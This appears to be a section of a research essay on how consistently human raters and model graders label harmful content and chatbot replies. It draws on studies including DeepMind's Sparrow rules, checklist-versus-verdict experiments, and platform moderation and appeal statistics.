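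Asking a narrower question can also raise agreement. This is one reason DeepMind's separate rules for Sparrow are hard to compare with a general question about harm. In *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, Heineking (2024) had a language model play people from different backgrounds and label passages of fan fiction. The simulated annotators agreed more when asked about a specific type of abuse, such as physical abuse, than about abuse in general, even though both prompts asked for a personal judgment. Adding written criteria and examples raised agreement further. Real people might respond differently, but a fair test of a policy should ask annotators with and without the policy equally specific questions.

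Trained annotators may agree partly for reasons that aren't written in their guidelines. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that three experienced annotators all agreed on whether a post was stigmatising 62% of the time. In the next round, a new annotator replaced one of them, and the figure fell to 39%. The newcomer's agreement with the two who stayed was barely above chance. This is only one person, who may have been a poor fit for the task, but we'd also expect this result if the experienced annotators had developed shared habits in discussion that a newcomer couldn't learn from the guidelines.

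Training and discussion also have limits. Annotators on the *ALTO* project had training sessions, worked examples and two rounds of discussion, but alpha still ranged from about 0.40 to 0.66 depending on the language and the label. This may be partly because the project selected posts with uncertain classifier predictions. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), detailed instructions and three rounds of training produced an alpha of 0.56 for toxicity. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) reports that student annotators with short guidelines met at least twice to discuss difficult tweets and often still couldn't agree.

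The kappa of 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues obtained from crowdworkers with a link to a document looks unusually high compared with these figures. Their task was a single yes-or-no question, which probably helped. A company that writes detailed guidelines for a harder task shouldn't count on the same level of agreement.

Agreement does not prove that annotators followed the guidelines. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a study of Arabic posts about anxiety, two annotators gave 511 of 1,000 posts the same label. Two reviewers then checked those 511 posts against the guidelines and changed 120 of the labels (23.5%). Some of the changes may reflect the reviewers' own reading of the categories, but a project that reviewed only disagreements would not have checked these posts.

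### The same annotator, weeks later

People would disagree on some labels even if they all held the same views, because individuals don't label consistently. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked people who spoke both German and English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. The annotators had a one-sentence definition and two examples, so they relied largely on their own judgment.

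The 22 people who finished both rounds and passed the attention checks gave a text the same label in both rounds 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Half the texts switched language between rounds, but this doesn't explain the changed labels, since people were slightly less consistent when the language stayed the same (72.3%).

In this study, two people agreed on a text's label 64.2% of the time and disagreed about 36% of the time. One person disagreed with their own earlier label on about 26% of texts, so much of the apparent difference of opinion between annotators may come from each annotator's own uncertainty. Majority votes were more consistent, with the same label in both rounds for 88.4% of texts.

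Individual consistency ranged from 20% to 91.6%. The lowest figure is far below what random guessing would usually give on a yes-or-no question. That person may have misread the answer buttons, whose order the researchers shuffled, rather than changed their mind about most of their answers.

Experts can be much more consistent. Abercrombie and colleagues cite an earlier project on abusive language in which closely supervised experts had a kappa of 0.89 with their own earlier labels. Expertise and supervision are more likely explanations than a strict policy, because Röttger and colleagues had reviewed the project's guidelines and found that they left considerable room for subjective judgment.

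In a smaller study, *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five members of a research team labelled toxic texts, and the researchers checked whether each person gave similar texts similar labels. Average consistency was between 86% and 91%, depending on how the labels were set up. These figures aren't comparable with the 74.5%, because nobody had to reproduce a judgment made weeks before.

None of these studies compared self-consistency with and without a detailed policy. A policy ought to help if people change their labels because they draw the line in a different place each time, but it won't help much if they change them because they are tired. One annotator in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* made more errors towards the end of each set, which the researchers attributed to lapses of attention or overload. A longer policy could make such errors more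 common.

### From hateful posts to chatbot replies

People can reach high agreement on the safety of chatbot replies when they have a policy. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators labelled the safety of responses under MLCommons' policy. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.786 over nine sets of responses, close to the figure for hateful posts with detailed guidelines. But it ranged from 0.475 to 1.0, and in the set with the lowest kappa, all three annotators agreed on only 64% of responses. The policy was the same for every set, so differences between the responses must have had a large effect on agreement.

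Borderline replies remain difficult to judge even when annotators are shown the relevant rule. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety test covering 13 language settings, ten annotators judged each reply in a sample. The researchers had written these replies to fall near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Annotators saw the reply, its risk category and the one rule that applied, and said whether the reply broke that rule. Individual answers matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time, and a majority of the ten matched it for 82.7% of replies. A language model had assigned the labels, so some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

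Neither project had a comparison group that labeled by overall impression, so neither shows how much the policy helped. A direct test would follow Röttger and colleagues' design and randomly assign people to label the same chatbot replies with no policy, a short definition or a detailed policy.

Such a test might well give different results. Each post in the hate speech experiment was at most 140 characters long, while a reply can run to several pages, and an annotator can overlook the one sentence that breaks the policy. A harmlessness policy may also cover weapons, medical advice, fraud and many other subjects, while a hate speech policy covers only one, so annotators have more rules to remember or look up.

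Judging a reply can also take specialist knowledge. Few people can tell whether a set of chemistry instructions would work, although most can recognize whom an insult is aimed at. Two annotators applying the same clause prohibiting "usable instructions" may therefore still disagree because one of them knows more chemistry.

Short definitions probably also fail for harmlessness labels, since "harmful" covers more than "hateful" and a one-line definition leaves even more undecided. The size of the gain from detailed guidelines is much less certain. Labeling chatbot replies involves more decisions that a policy could settle, but also more chances to misread the policy, and the existing studies don't show which matters more.

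## Splitting harm into separate questions

A company can give raters a whole policy and ask for one verdict, or ask about each clause separately. Using the same chatbot dialogues, DeepMind compared separate questions with a single general question about harm. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of how question wording affects agreement about chatbot replies.

### DeepMind's comparison

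In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions. Most are a single sentence, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", and a rater can understand each one without reading the others. The researchers kept the rules narrow partly because earlier researchers had argued that broad terms such as "toxicity" are ambiguous. They added one general rule for comparison, against making "statements that could be considered harmful".

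They then collected 1,078 dialogues in which people tried to make an early version of the chatbot misbehave. In 538, the person tried to get it to break one specific rule, and in the other 540, the person tried to get it to break the general rule. Other people re-rated every dialogue under all the rules, with two raters for each rule. The raters used a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers dropped the "unsure" answers and reduced the rest to yes or no.

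To make the comparison fair, they merged the answers about specific rules into one label for whether the chatbot had broken any of the rules.

| Question | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot break any specific harm rule? | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.59 |
| Did the chatbot break the general harm rule? | 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.46 |

The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But even the higher figure is below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions. When raters in the same study picked the best of three replies overall, alpha was 0.44.

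Agreement rose even though the specific rules are very short. A one-line rule against threats leaves a rater little to decide, unlike the short definition of hate speech that Röttger and colleagues tested, which didn't raise agreement. Narrowing the question therefore seems to help even without long guidelines, as it did for Heineking's simulated annotators.

However, the two labels cover different behaviour. Sparrow's harm rules also prohibit pretending to have a body, claiming to have feelings and inventing a life history. A chatbot that says it had toast for breakfast breaks one of these rules, but few people would call the remark harmful. Such claims are also easy to spot, and they were common. Among the ratings DeepMind collected to train its models, 41% of those for the rule on feelings and opinions recorded a violation, compared with 9% for the rule on threats. Some of the extra agreement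 may therefore be about whether the chatbot claimed to be human.

The merged label also differs from one person's verdict because it has to combine answers from several people. There were at least 11 specific harm rules, and no rater judged more than five rules for a dialogue. One strict rater can flag a dialogue under the general rule but has less influence on the merged label. It is hard to say how much this affected the result.

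Asking about each rule separately also takes more people. If each person rates five rules, getting two ratings on all 23 rules takes at least ten people per dialogue, compared with two people for the general rule. Glaese and colleagues did this only for the comparison, not in their usual data collection. They expect specific rules to be easier to apply, but note that nobody can keep more than a handful in mind at once.

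### Some rules are harder than others

Glaese and colleagues also calculated agreement for each rule and described agreement on the general harm rule as "middling". Some specific rules therefore had lower agreement than the general one.

The rule against microaggressions was among those with low agreement. It prohibits statements that show bias against historically marginalised groups "in subtle ways", so a rater has to work out what a remark implies and how a member of the group would take it. By comparison, a rater can usually see whether the chatbot has claimed to have a body. Glaese and colleagues suggest that better instructions, more training or structured debate might raise agreement on the subtle rules.

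In one such debate, the researchers discussed whether Sparrow had replied acceptably to a user who asked for help finding a boyfriend. One thought that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it had only assumed the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said, and the first agreed. A third noticed a different flaw, because Sparrow had said it was "clearly not a male" without making clear that it has no gender. They concluded that the reply didn't break the rule they had started with but might break another. A rater working alone could easily have stopped at the first answer.

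Language models show a similar spread between questions. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models answer six yes-or-no questions about each chatbot reply, including whether it was safe, whether it explained its decision and whether it took account of the user's culture. They translated the replies into five languages and checked whether each model's answers stayed the same. For replies to requests such as financial advice, alpha for the question about explanations ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 across models. For culture it ranged from 0.09 to 0.75, and for safety from 0.09 to 0.58, leaving out a model that gave the same answer every time.

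These alphas measure stability rather than agreement between raters, and the low ones for safety are partly an effect of prevalence. The model with an alpha of 0.09 gave matching safety answers 98.7% of the time. Still, a rater can find an explanation in the text, while safety and cultural sensitivity require judging how the text might affect someone.

Agreement can be fairly high when people check for a single named problem. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable patterns in AI replies, six annotators each labelled 30 replies, judging whether each reply was an instance of one given violation. Their answers matched a model grader's 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and kappa between the annotators was within 0.05 of that. But the annotators were told which violation to look for. A rater applying a long policy to a new reply has to work that out first, and can miss a violation by not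 checking for it.

### Harms that are not on the list

A rater who answers only the listed questions cannot record a harm that the list leaves out. Glaese and colleagues looked for such harms in 566 dialogues in which people had targeted the general rule (the agreement comparison used 540). They picked out 36 that someone had judged harmful under the general rule but in which the two re-raters had not both found a violation of a specific rule. One of the researchers read all 36 and confirmed that 19 contained a harm that no specific rule covered.

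Some of these were serious. In five dialogues the chatbot gave advice on killing or poisoning people, and in three it gave advice on suicide. In others it endorsed theft or pretended to reveal a user's private data. A few were trivial, such as recommending white lies to avoid hurting feelings, or saying that some people look funny. The 19 dialogues are 3.4% of the total, but the true share could be higher because the researcher read only the 36 that the search picked out.

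None of Sparrow's rules mentions crime, so two careful raters using the list could agree that the story about the stolen coat breaks no rule, even if it included a full guide to removing security tags. Raters using a checklist can therefore agree on a wrong answer. DeepMind never meant its rules to be complete, and a company could add a clause on crime.

General questions also miss some harms. When Glaese and colleagues asked people to attack the general rule, they gave them the specific rules as examples of harm. People still seldom got the chatbot to give financial advice, apparently because they didn't think of it. Those who directly targeted the rule against financial advice succeeded more often. A rater reading a dialogue may likewise not think of financial advice as a harm unless asked about it specifically.

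One compromise is to ask all the specific questions and then "Is the reply harmful in any other way?" Raters could then report advice on poisoning, but this would bring back the question on which they agree least. If a yes to any question counts as a violation, disagreements about the last one would affect the final verdict.

### What the classifier learned

DeepMind also tested whether separate rules make it easier to train a safety classifier. Glaese and colleagues used 70% of the 538 dialogues that targeted specific rules for training and the other 30% for testing. They counted a rule as broken if either of the two raters thought the chatbot had broken it.

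The researchers trained two classifiers on these labels. The general classifier predicted only whether a dialogue broke any rule. The rule-by-rule classifier took the text of a rule and the dialogue as input and predicted whether the dialogue broke that rule. To get an overall score, the researchers ran the rule-by-rule classifier on every rule and took the highest probability of a violation.

They compared the two by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen violating dialogue a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

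| Training data | Rule-by-rule classifier | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (about 380 dialogues) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of it (about 190 dialogues) | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule-by-rule classifier did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. This matters for harmful content because collecting examples means exposing people to them. The result isn't surprising, since each dialogue provides one label for the general classifier but a label per rule for the rule-by-rule classifier. The rule-by-rule classifier could also use what the language model had already learned about the words in the rule. The general classifier wasn't given the rules, so some of the gap may come from this difference in design.

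The higher AUC shows that separate rules are easier to learn. That would also be true of clear but badly chosen rules, so it does not show that labels from specific rules are more accurate. Both classifiers learned from the specific-rule labels, and the researchers tested how well each predicted more labels of the same kind. The comparison left out the answers to the general harm question. If a dialogue gave advice on poisoning but broke no specific rule, the test would count it as harmless, and flagging it would lower a classifier's score. To find out which labels are more accurate, researchers would have to compare both kinds with an independent standard, such as careful verdicts from experts who had used neither method.

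### From clause answers to one verdict

A developer that asks raters about ten clauses usually still needs a single decision about whether to block a reply or count it as a failure. The simplest method is to call a reply harmful if a rater flags any clause, but small errors on separate clauses then add up.

Suppose that a policy has ten clauses, and that a rater looking at a harmless reply wrongly flags each clause 2% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters disagree about a given clause when one flags it and the other doesn't, which happens on 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4%, of harmless replies. For the verdict, we first need the chance that a rater flags at least one clause:

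q = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183

Two raters then disagree about the verdict on 2q(1 − q), or about 30%, of harmless replies. The same calculation for other policy lengths gives:

| Clauses | One rater wrongly flags the reply | Two raters disagree on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 17% |
| 10 | 18% | 30% |
| 20 | 33% | 44% |

A developer could therefore report 96% agreement on every clause while its raters disagree about the verdict on nearly a third of harmless replies. With ten clauses, disagreement on the verdict would fall back to 4% only if raters wrongly flagged each clause just 0.2% of the time.

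This is close to a worst case because it assumes that mistakes are independent. A rater's mistakes often fall on the same replies. For example, a rater may wrongly flag three clauses at once because a reply mentions a frightening subject. If all the mistakes fell on the same 2% of replies, disagreement on the verdict would stay at 4%. Real policies probably fall between these two cases.

Merging can make raters agree more on harmful replies. Suppose each rater has an independent 80% chance of noticing each broken clause. Two raters would disagree on the verdict 32% of the time if a reply breaks one clause, but less than 2% of the time if it breaks three. Sparrow has separate rules against insults, harassment and attacks on someone's identity, and a slur could break all three. Two raters might choose different rules and still agree that the chatbot broke one. This may partly explain why DeepMind's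 merged label had higher agreement than the general question, despite the errors that merging can add.

Other methods of combining answers have drawbacks too. A developer could require two flagged clauses before calling a reply harmful. In the ten-clause example, this would cut a rater's wrong verdicts on harmless replies from 18% to under 2%. But a reply with working bomb instructions would also pass if it broke only the clause on weapons.

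With three raters, the order of the steps also matters. If each rater reaches a verdict and the majority verdict is used, about 9% of harmless replies in the example end up labelled harmful. If the raters instead decide each clause by majority and the developer then combines the results, only about 1% do. But the clause-by-clause method can pass a reply that all three raters consider harmful. This happens when each rater flags a different clause, so no clause has a majority.

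DeepMind combined the rules in two ways. For the classifier test, it used the highest probability of a violation across the rules. For training Sparrow, it averaged the scores for the rules and added the average to a score for how much people would like the reply. With an average, good scores on other rules can offset a violation, which can't happen if only the worst score counts. Glaese and colleagues point out that anyone who keeps the separate answers can change the weights later. For example, a company that decided to allow more detail in fiction could recalculate its verdicts without having raters reread everything.

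Developers still merge long lists of answers into a single label. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses model graders to score a model's replies, and its reasoning before it replies, on twenty safety principles, then applies a threshold to decide whether each is unsafe. On a balanced sample of 80 examples, Cohen's kappa between the graders and people was 0.71 for the reasoning and 0.74 for the final replies. Those figures measure agreement on the merged label, so they don't show whether people and graders applied it for the same reasons.

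### Ticking features or judging a violation

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that raters who are asked about the parts of a rule often apply a different standard from raters who are asked whether somebody broke it. So far we have assumed that the standard is the same.

The researchers invented four short codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a policy on dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three things. The forum guidelines, for example, prohibited threats, obscene language, and negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion. For each code, they gathered 2,000 photos or comments and had 20 people label each one in each of two conditions.

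In the checklist condition, people ticked which of three features were present in a photo or comment. They didn't see the code, and nobody told them that their answers would decide whether it had been violated. The researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of the three. In the verdict condition, people read the code, said whether the photo or comment violated it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two methods should give the same results.

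The checklist produced more violations under all four codes. For meals and dogs, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation averaged 15 to 20 percentage points higher with the checklist than in the verdict condition. For clothing and comments, the gap was under 8 points.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each photo and comment separately. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the forum comments. The figure for comments is weak evidence on its own, because a test at the usual 5% threshold can find a difference in up to 5% of cases by chance. The average gap for comments was still statistically significant, but the effect appeared on fewer individual items than in the other three categories, and comments are the closest of the four to harmlessness labels.

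The gap was usually larger for contentious cases, which the researchers defined as those where at least 20% of people in the checklist condition disagreed with the rest. Among contentious meals, 63% got significantly different results. The researchers had also picked photos and comments that arguably had at least one prohibited feature, so an ordinary sample would probably show smaller differences.

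Merging three answers into one can raise the number of violations, as in the ten-clause example, but it doesn't fully explain the gap. For 11 of the 12 features, people in the verdict condition were also less likely to tick the feature itself. Merging then widens this difference. If people tick each of three independent features 30% of the time in one condition and 25% in the other, they tick at least one 66% and 58% of the time, so a gap of 5 points becomes 8.

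The researchers tested several other explanations. People in the verdict condition knew what the code was for, which might change what they counted as, say, high skin exposure. So a third group filled in the checklist after reading some context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed from the verdicts, and the context raised the share of comments with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%. Asking for the verdict after the features had no significant effect, and neither did asking whether the photo or comment complied with the code.

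Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation. Wrongly saying that somebody broke the dress code could get that person into trouble, so people may want to be surer before saying it than before describing a skirt as short. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

The same split could occur between two raters using the same harmlessness policy. One might be asked whether the story about the stolen coat "describes how to defeat a security device", and tick yes because the character removes the tag. The other might read the clause on usable instructions, be asked whether the assistant violated it, and say no because the description is vague.

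Because both conditions rest on the same written code, the experiment compares checklists with verdicts and can't show whether policies work better than overall impressions for harmlessness labels. It also measures how often people find violations, not how well they agree with one another. These limits are easy to miss because Balagopalan and colleagues call the checklist condition "descriptive" but don't use the word as Röttger and colleagues do. Balagopalan and colleagues say that both of Röttger's approaches would count as descriptive in the sense they use.

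The difference also affects models trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers on labels from each condition and tested them on unseen verdicts. Those trained on checklist labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more violations. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from replacing 20% to 40% of the training labels with noise, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching a small model from checklist labels to verdicts raised accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the checklist labels raised it by 2.1%.

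This test has the same limitation as DeepMind's. In both, the classifiers that did better had learned from the same kind of labels used to test them. DeepMind used labels built from separate rules, while Balagopalan and colleagues used verdicts. A classifier generally does best when its training and test labels come from the same question, so neither experiment shows which question gives more accurate labels.

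Balagopalan and colleagues argue for using verdicts. If the purpose of an automated system is to reproduce the decisions people would make under a rule, a model that is systematically harsher than people is wrong. They leave open whether people ought to establish the facts before reaching a verdict, and point out that courts usually don't ask jurors to report on the facts first. For a harmlessness policy, the answer may depend on the clause. The benefit of the doubt seems appropriate when a flag could get a user banned, but less so when judging whether a model has given out instructions for a poison.

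### Agreeing on the verdict but not the clause

Two raters can both call a reply harmful because of different clauses. In the ten-clause example, both raters flag the same harmless reply about 3% of the time. They flag a clause in common in only about 12% of those cases. The rest still count as agreement on the verdict, although the raters flagged different clauses.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement in *FIGS*, which tested chatbots for sycophancy (unwarranted agreement or flattery) and for whether they respond properly to what users say about their feelings. The procedure is similar to harm labeling, though these aren't harm labels in the usual sense. Three annotators read ten-message conversations and scored each problem from 1 (a pass) to 4 (severe). They also cited the rules the chatbot had broken, from a list of seven for sycophancy and three for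 responding to feelings.

The researchers measured the overlap between two annotators' cited rules by dividing the number of rules both cited by the number at least one cited. If one annotator cites rule A and the other cites A and B, the overlap is 0.5. It is 1 if their lists are identical and 0 if they share no rules. The averages below leave out pairs in which neither annotator cited a rule.

| | Sycophancy | Responding to feelings |
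|---|---|---|
| Overlap in cited rules, all pairs | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Overlap, pairs that gave the same severity score | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Annotators therefore mostly cited the same rules when they agreed on how bad a conversation was, but often did not when they disagreed. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that the low overall figures don't mean that annotators saw different things in the conversations. The score falls sharply when the lists are short, since one extra rule can halve it. An annotator who passes a conversation also has no rules to cite, so if another gives it a 2, the overlap is zero even if both noticed the same sentence and only one thought it bad enough to count.

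This is a fair defence, but conversations on which annotators agree about severity are probably also the clearest, so an overlap of 0.83 is unlikely to hold for borderline cases. Annotators gave the same score only 53% to 55% of the time, although more than 90% of scores were within one point of each other. The figures also suggest that, for sycophancy, at least two-thirds of the exact matches were conversations that both annotators had passed. When at least one annotator saw a problem, they agreed on its severity in at most about 28% of cases.

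Agreement also varied by rule, with two annotators making the same decision about whether to cite a rule between 66% and 97% of the time. Agreement was lowest for the rule against distorting what a user had said about their own experience, which requires comparing the reply closely with the user's words. Agreement on some other rules may be high because violations are rare. For example, annotators agreed 92% of the time on the rule that a chatbot should change its position when it gets good new evidence, but when the researchers tested eight chatbots, their model grader never found a violation of that rule.

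Agreement on which clause applies matters most when somebody has to act on the label. A developer fixing a chatbot needs to know whether raters objected to the instructions in the coat story or to its sympathetic thief, because the two problems need different fixes. A user who appeals a ban can only contest a stated reason. And if raters reach the same verdict through different clauses, editing one of those clauses may end their agreement.

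## What platform moderation shows about trained reviewers and written rules

Social media companies were paying people to apply written policies long before AI developers needed harmlessness labels. TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than the law.

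### From rulebook to appeal

Moderation starts with a rulebook, whose clauses can be very specific. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes sample rules for online advertisements. One prohibits pictures of catastrophes but allows coffins, urns and funerals. Another allows a badly damaged car if the people in the picture have only minor injuries.

Training teaches reviewers how the company interprets its rules, so changing the training can change the labels. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta reported a higher prevalence of nudity and graphic violence on Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. It attributed the increases largely to improved reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Without that explanation, someone comparing the two quarters could easily have concluded that users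 were posting more of this content.

A single reviewer often makes the first decision. On Reddit, volunteers write the rules for each community and mostly enforce them alone. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) describe teams that add guidelines after difficult incidents and consult each other when unsure. But they also cite a new moderator whose only instruction was to do whatever seemed to make the community better.

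*BAN-PL* (2023) reports that on the Polish site Wykop, five trained moderators separately judge each item that users report, and the majority decides. Reviewing every case this way takes a lot of labor, so *Venire* tested a model that predicts which comments moderators will disagree about and sends only those to a panel. In one simulation, sending a third of comments to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. In another, where crowdworkers applied a real Reddit rule, 60% of comments had to go to panels to achieve this.

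A user who disagrees with a moderation decision can appeal. Wykop gives appeals to moderators who had no part in the first decision. Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body, and Meta must implement its Oversight Board's decisions on cases.

Appeals can also lead to changes in the rules. Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, 2026). The Board counted implementation or progress on 74% of the more than 300 recommendations it had made since January 2021 (Oversight Board, *2024 Annual Report*, 2025).

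A policy revision can reverse the correct label for a post. Magdy and colleagues write that Facebook had banned posts containing the Arabic word "shahid" (martyr), and announced in July 2024 that it had lifted the ban for posts that broke no other rule. A reviewer who removed such a post before the change and one who kept it up afterwards would both have followed the policy.

### Three kinds of agreement

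A reviewer can agree with other reviewers, with a senior reviewer at the same company, or with people outside it. When a company measures "accuracy" by checking decisions against a senior reviewer's reading of the policy, the figure shows how well reviewers have learned that reading, but not whether outsiders would read the policy the same way or support it.

Suppose a company prohibits praise for terrorists, and reviewers judge 1,000 reported posts. In 300 of them, someone mourns a dead member of a militant group. Their senior reviewer counts mourning as praise and would remove these posts, but an outside body would leave them up. The two agree about the other 700. Each reviewer has learned the senior reviewer's interpretation but makes independent mistakes on 5% of posts.

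Two reviewers then agree whenever both are right or both are wrong by the senior reviewer's standard:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Of the 700 undisputed posts, a reviewer agrees with the outside body on 665 (95%). On the 300 disputed posts, the two agree only when the reviewer makes a mistake, which happens on 15. In total, they agree on 680 of the 1,000 posts, or 68%.

The company could respond by training reviewers until they make no mistakes, or by adopting the outside body's interpretation and leaving the training as it is.

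| | At first | Perfect training | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers agree | 90.5% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Reviewer agrees with senior reviewer | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Reviewer agrees with outside body | 68% | 70% | 95% |

Perfect training hardly improves agreement with the outside body, and the new interpretation does not change the company's internal figures. An AI developer that checks its raters only against its own policy team would also miss disagreement with people outside the company.

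### How often moderators agree

Large platforms publish accuracy and error rates, but apparently not how often two reviewers give the same post the same label. In 2024, *Venire* identified only two studies that had directly measured disagreement between moderators, both on Reddit.

*Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) reports how often moderators disagreed with each other on a forum where people post an opinion and others try to argue them out of it. Four of the community's 19 moderators reviewed 134 old comments, with two moderators judging each one. The researchers chose a mixture of comments moderators had removed, comments users had reported but moderators had kept, and comments nobody had objected to. The moderators disagreed with each other 14% of the time (the paper's discussion section gives 16%).

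They disagreed more often with a moderator's original decision, 26% of the time. The survey's layout confused some of them, which may have contributed. The four volunteers may also think more alike than the full team does. Koshy and colleagues call these results preliminary because the survey was small.

The other study, by Lucas and colleagues in 2019, found 23% disagreement among moderators on 222 comments, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. That is well below the 0.78 that crowdworkers with detailed guidelines reached on hate speech, even though the moderators were working on a forum they knew. The tasks differ too much to show that crowdworkers are more consistent, but the result does show that experience enforcing rules doesn't guarantee high agreement.

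An older result from the technology site Slashdot looks much better. Moderators there reviewed each other's decisions and called 92% of them "fair". This is an easier test, because a moderator can call a decision fair even if they probably wouldn't have made the same one.

Three Wykop moderators also relabelled tweets from a Polish research dataset. Their average kappa was 0.59, but they called only 40% of the tweets offensive. *BAN-PL* concludes that Wykop's policy differs notably from the guidelines that dataset annotators usually follow. The moderators also lacked the surrounding conversation, which they can normally see.

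The companies' own error rates depend heavily on whether they are a percentage of removals or of all content. Meta estimated in 2025 that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, and that these mistakes affected less than one in 1,000 of all the items people produced. Neither figure includes harmful posts that Meta left up. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* again uses the more flattering base, reporting that less than 0.1% of content was wrongly removed.

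TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items. If that rate applied to every removal, about 220,000 of them would have been wrong.

### Who appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves since the act took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

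Neither percentage is an error rate for ordinary decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think the platform was wrong, and only some of them go on to an outside body. Others may never manage to appeal. The law firm Slaughter and May reports a preliminary finding by the Commission that Meta's system for challenging decisions doesn't meet the act's requirements.

The largest recent set of outside decisions with a detailed breakdown is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre is an independent dispute body whose staff judge whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. They disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which they saw the content. The rate was 52% for posts the platform had removed and 63% for posts it had left up.

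In one case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did.

These cases come from people and organisations that chose to submit a dispute, and the mix of complaints strongly affects the overall disagreement rate. Nearly half of the reviewed cases (1,433) were about alleged hate speech that a platform had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. Without these cases, the rate falls from 59% to 48%.

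The Centre ruled for the user by default in another 7,378 cases because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Including these cases would raise the rate to 88%, but nobody judged the content in them. Most of them involved suspended accounts. The Centre saw the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, and it overturned only 35% of those.

A high reversal rate is compatible with a low error rate. The Centre overturned 41 of the 83 TikTok removals it reviewed (49%), but TikTok would make far more than 41 mistakes even if its 99.2% accuracy figure were correct. The 83 cases weren't a random sample, so their reversal rate can't confirm or refute that figure.

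The Oversight Board is even more selective. In its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), the Board's co-chairs say that a focus on elections influenced which cases it took that year. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, its "summary" decisions cover posts on which Meta reversed its own decision after the Board chose the case. Including them in a reversal rate would count Meta's own corrections as the Board's disagreements. The Board publishes the outcome of each case, but the percentage reversed would be a poor measure of how often Meta's reviewers make mistakes.

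The Oversight Board considers Meta's values and human rights commitments as well as its policies, so it may reverse a decision because it objects to the rule, even if the reviewer applied the rule correctly.

### Moderators and the people they moderate

On r/ChangeMyView, Koshy and colleagues also compared moderators' decisions with the opinions of 798 users. Each user saw five comments, most of which somebody had reported, and said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the real moderators would do. They saw the community's five rules only after answering, then rated their support for each rule and went back to mark which rules each comment broke.

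Users' average support for each rule was at least 4.1 out of 5, except for a ban on accusing others of arguing in bad faith, which scored 3.5. But users' opinions on particular comments were only loosely correlated with the moderators' decisions (0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule).

The lowest correlation was for a rule that users strongly supported. It requires a direct reply to a post to challenge some part of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question. Moderators had removed 80% of the comments that users reported under this rule, while users expected them to remove 39%. In one removed comment, the writer said only that they had long felt the same way, which a user with no rule to apply has little reason to delete.

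Reading the rules brought users closer to the moderators in how often they found a violation, but it didn't clearly improve agreement about which comments broke the rules. Twitter's definition of hateful conduct had a similar effect in the experiment by Ross and colleagues. The moderators also have longer guidelines, which users didn't see in the survey. Reddit hides the text of removed comments, so users can't easily learn from past decisions.

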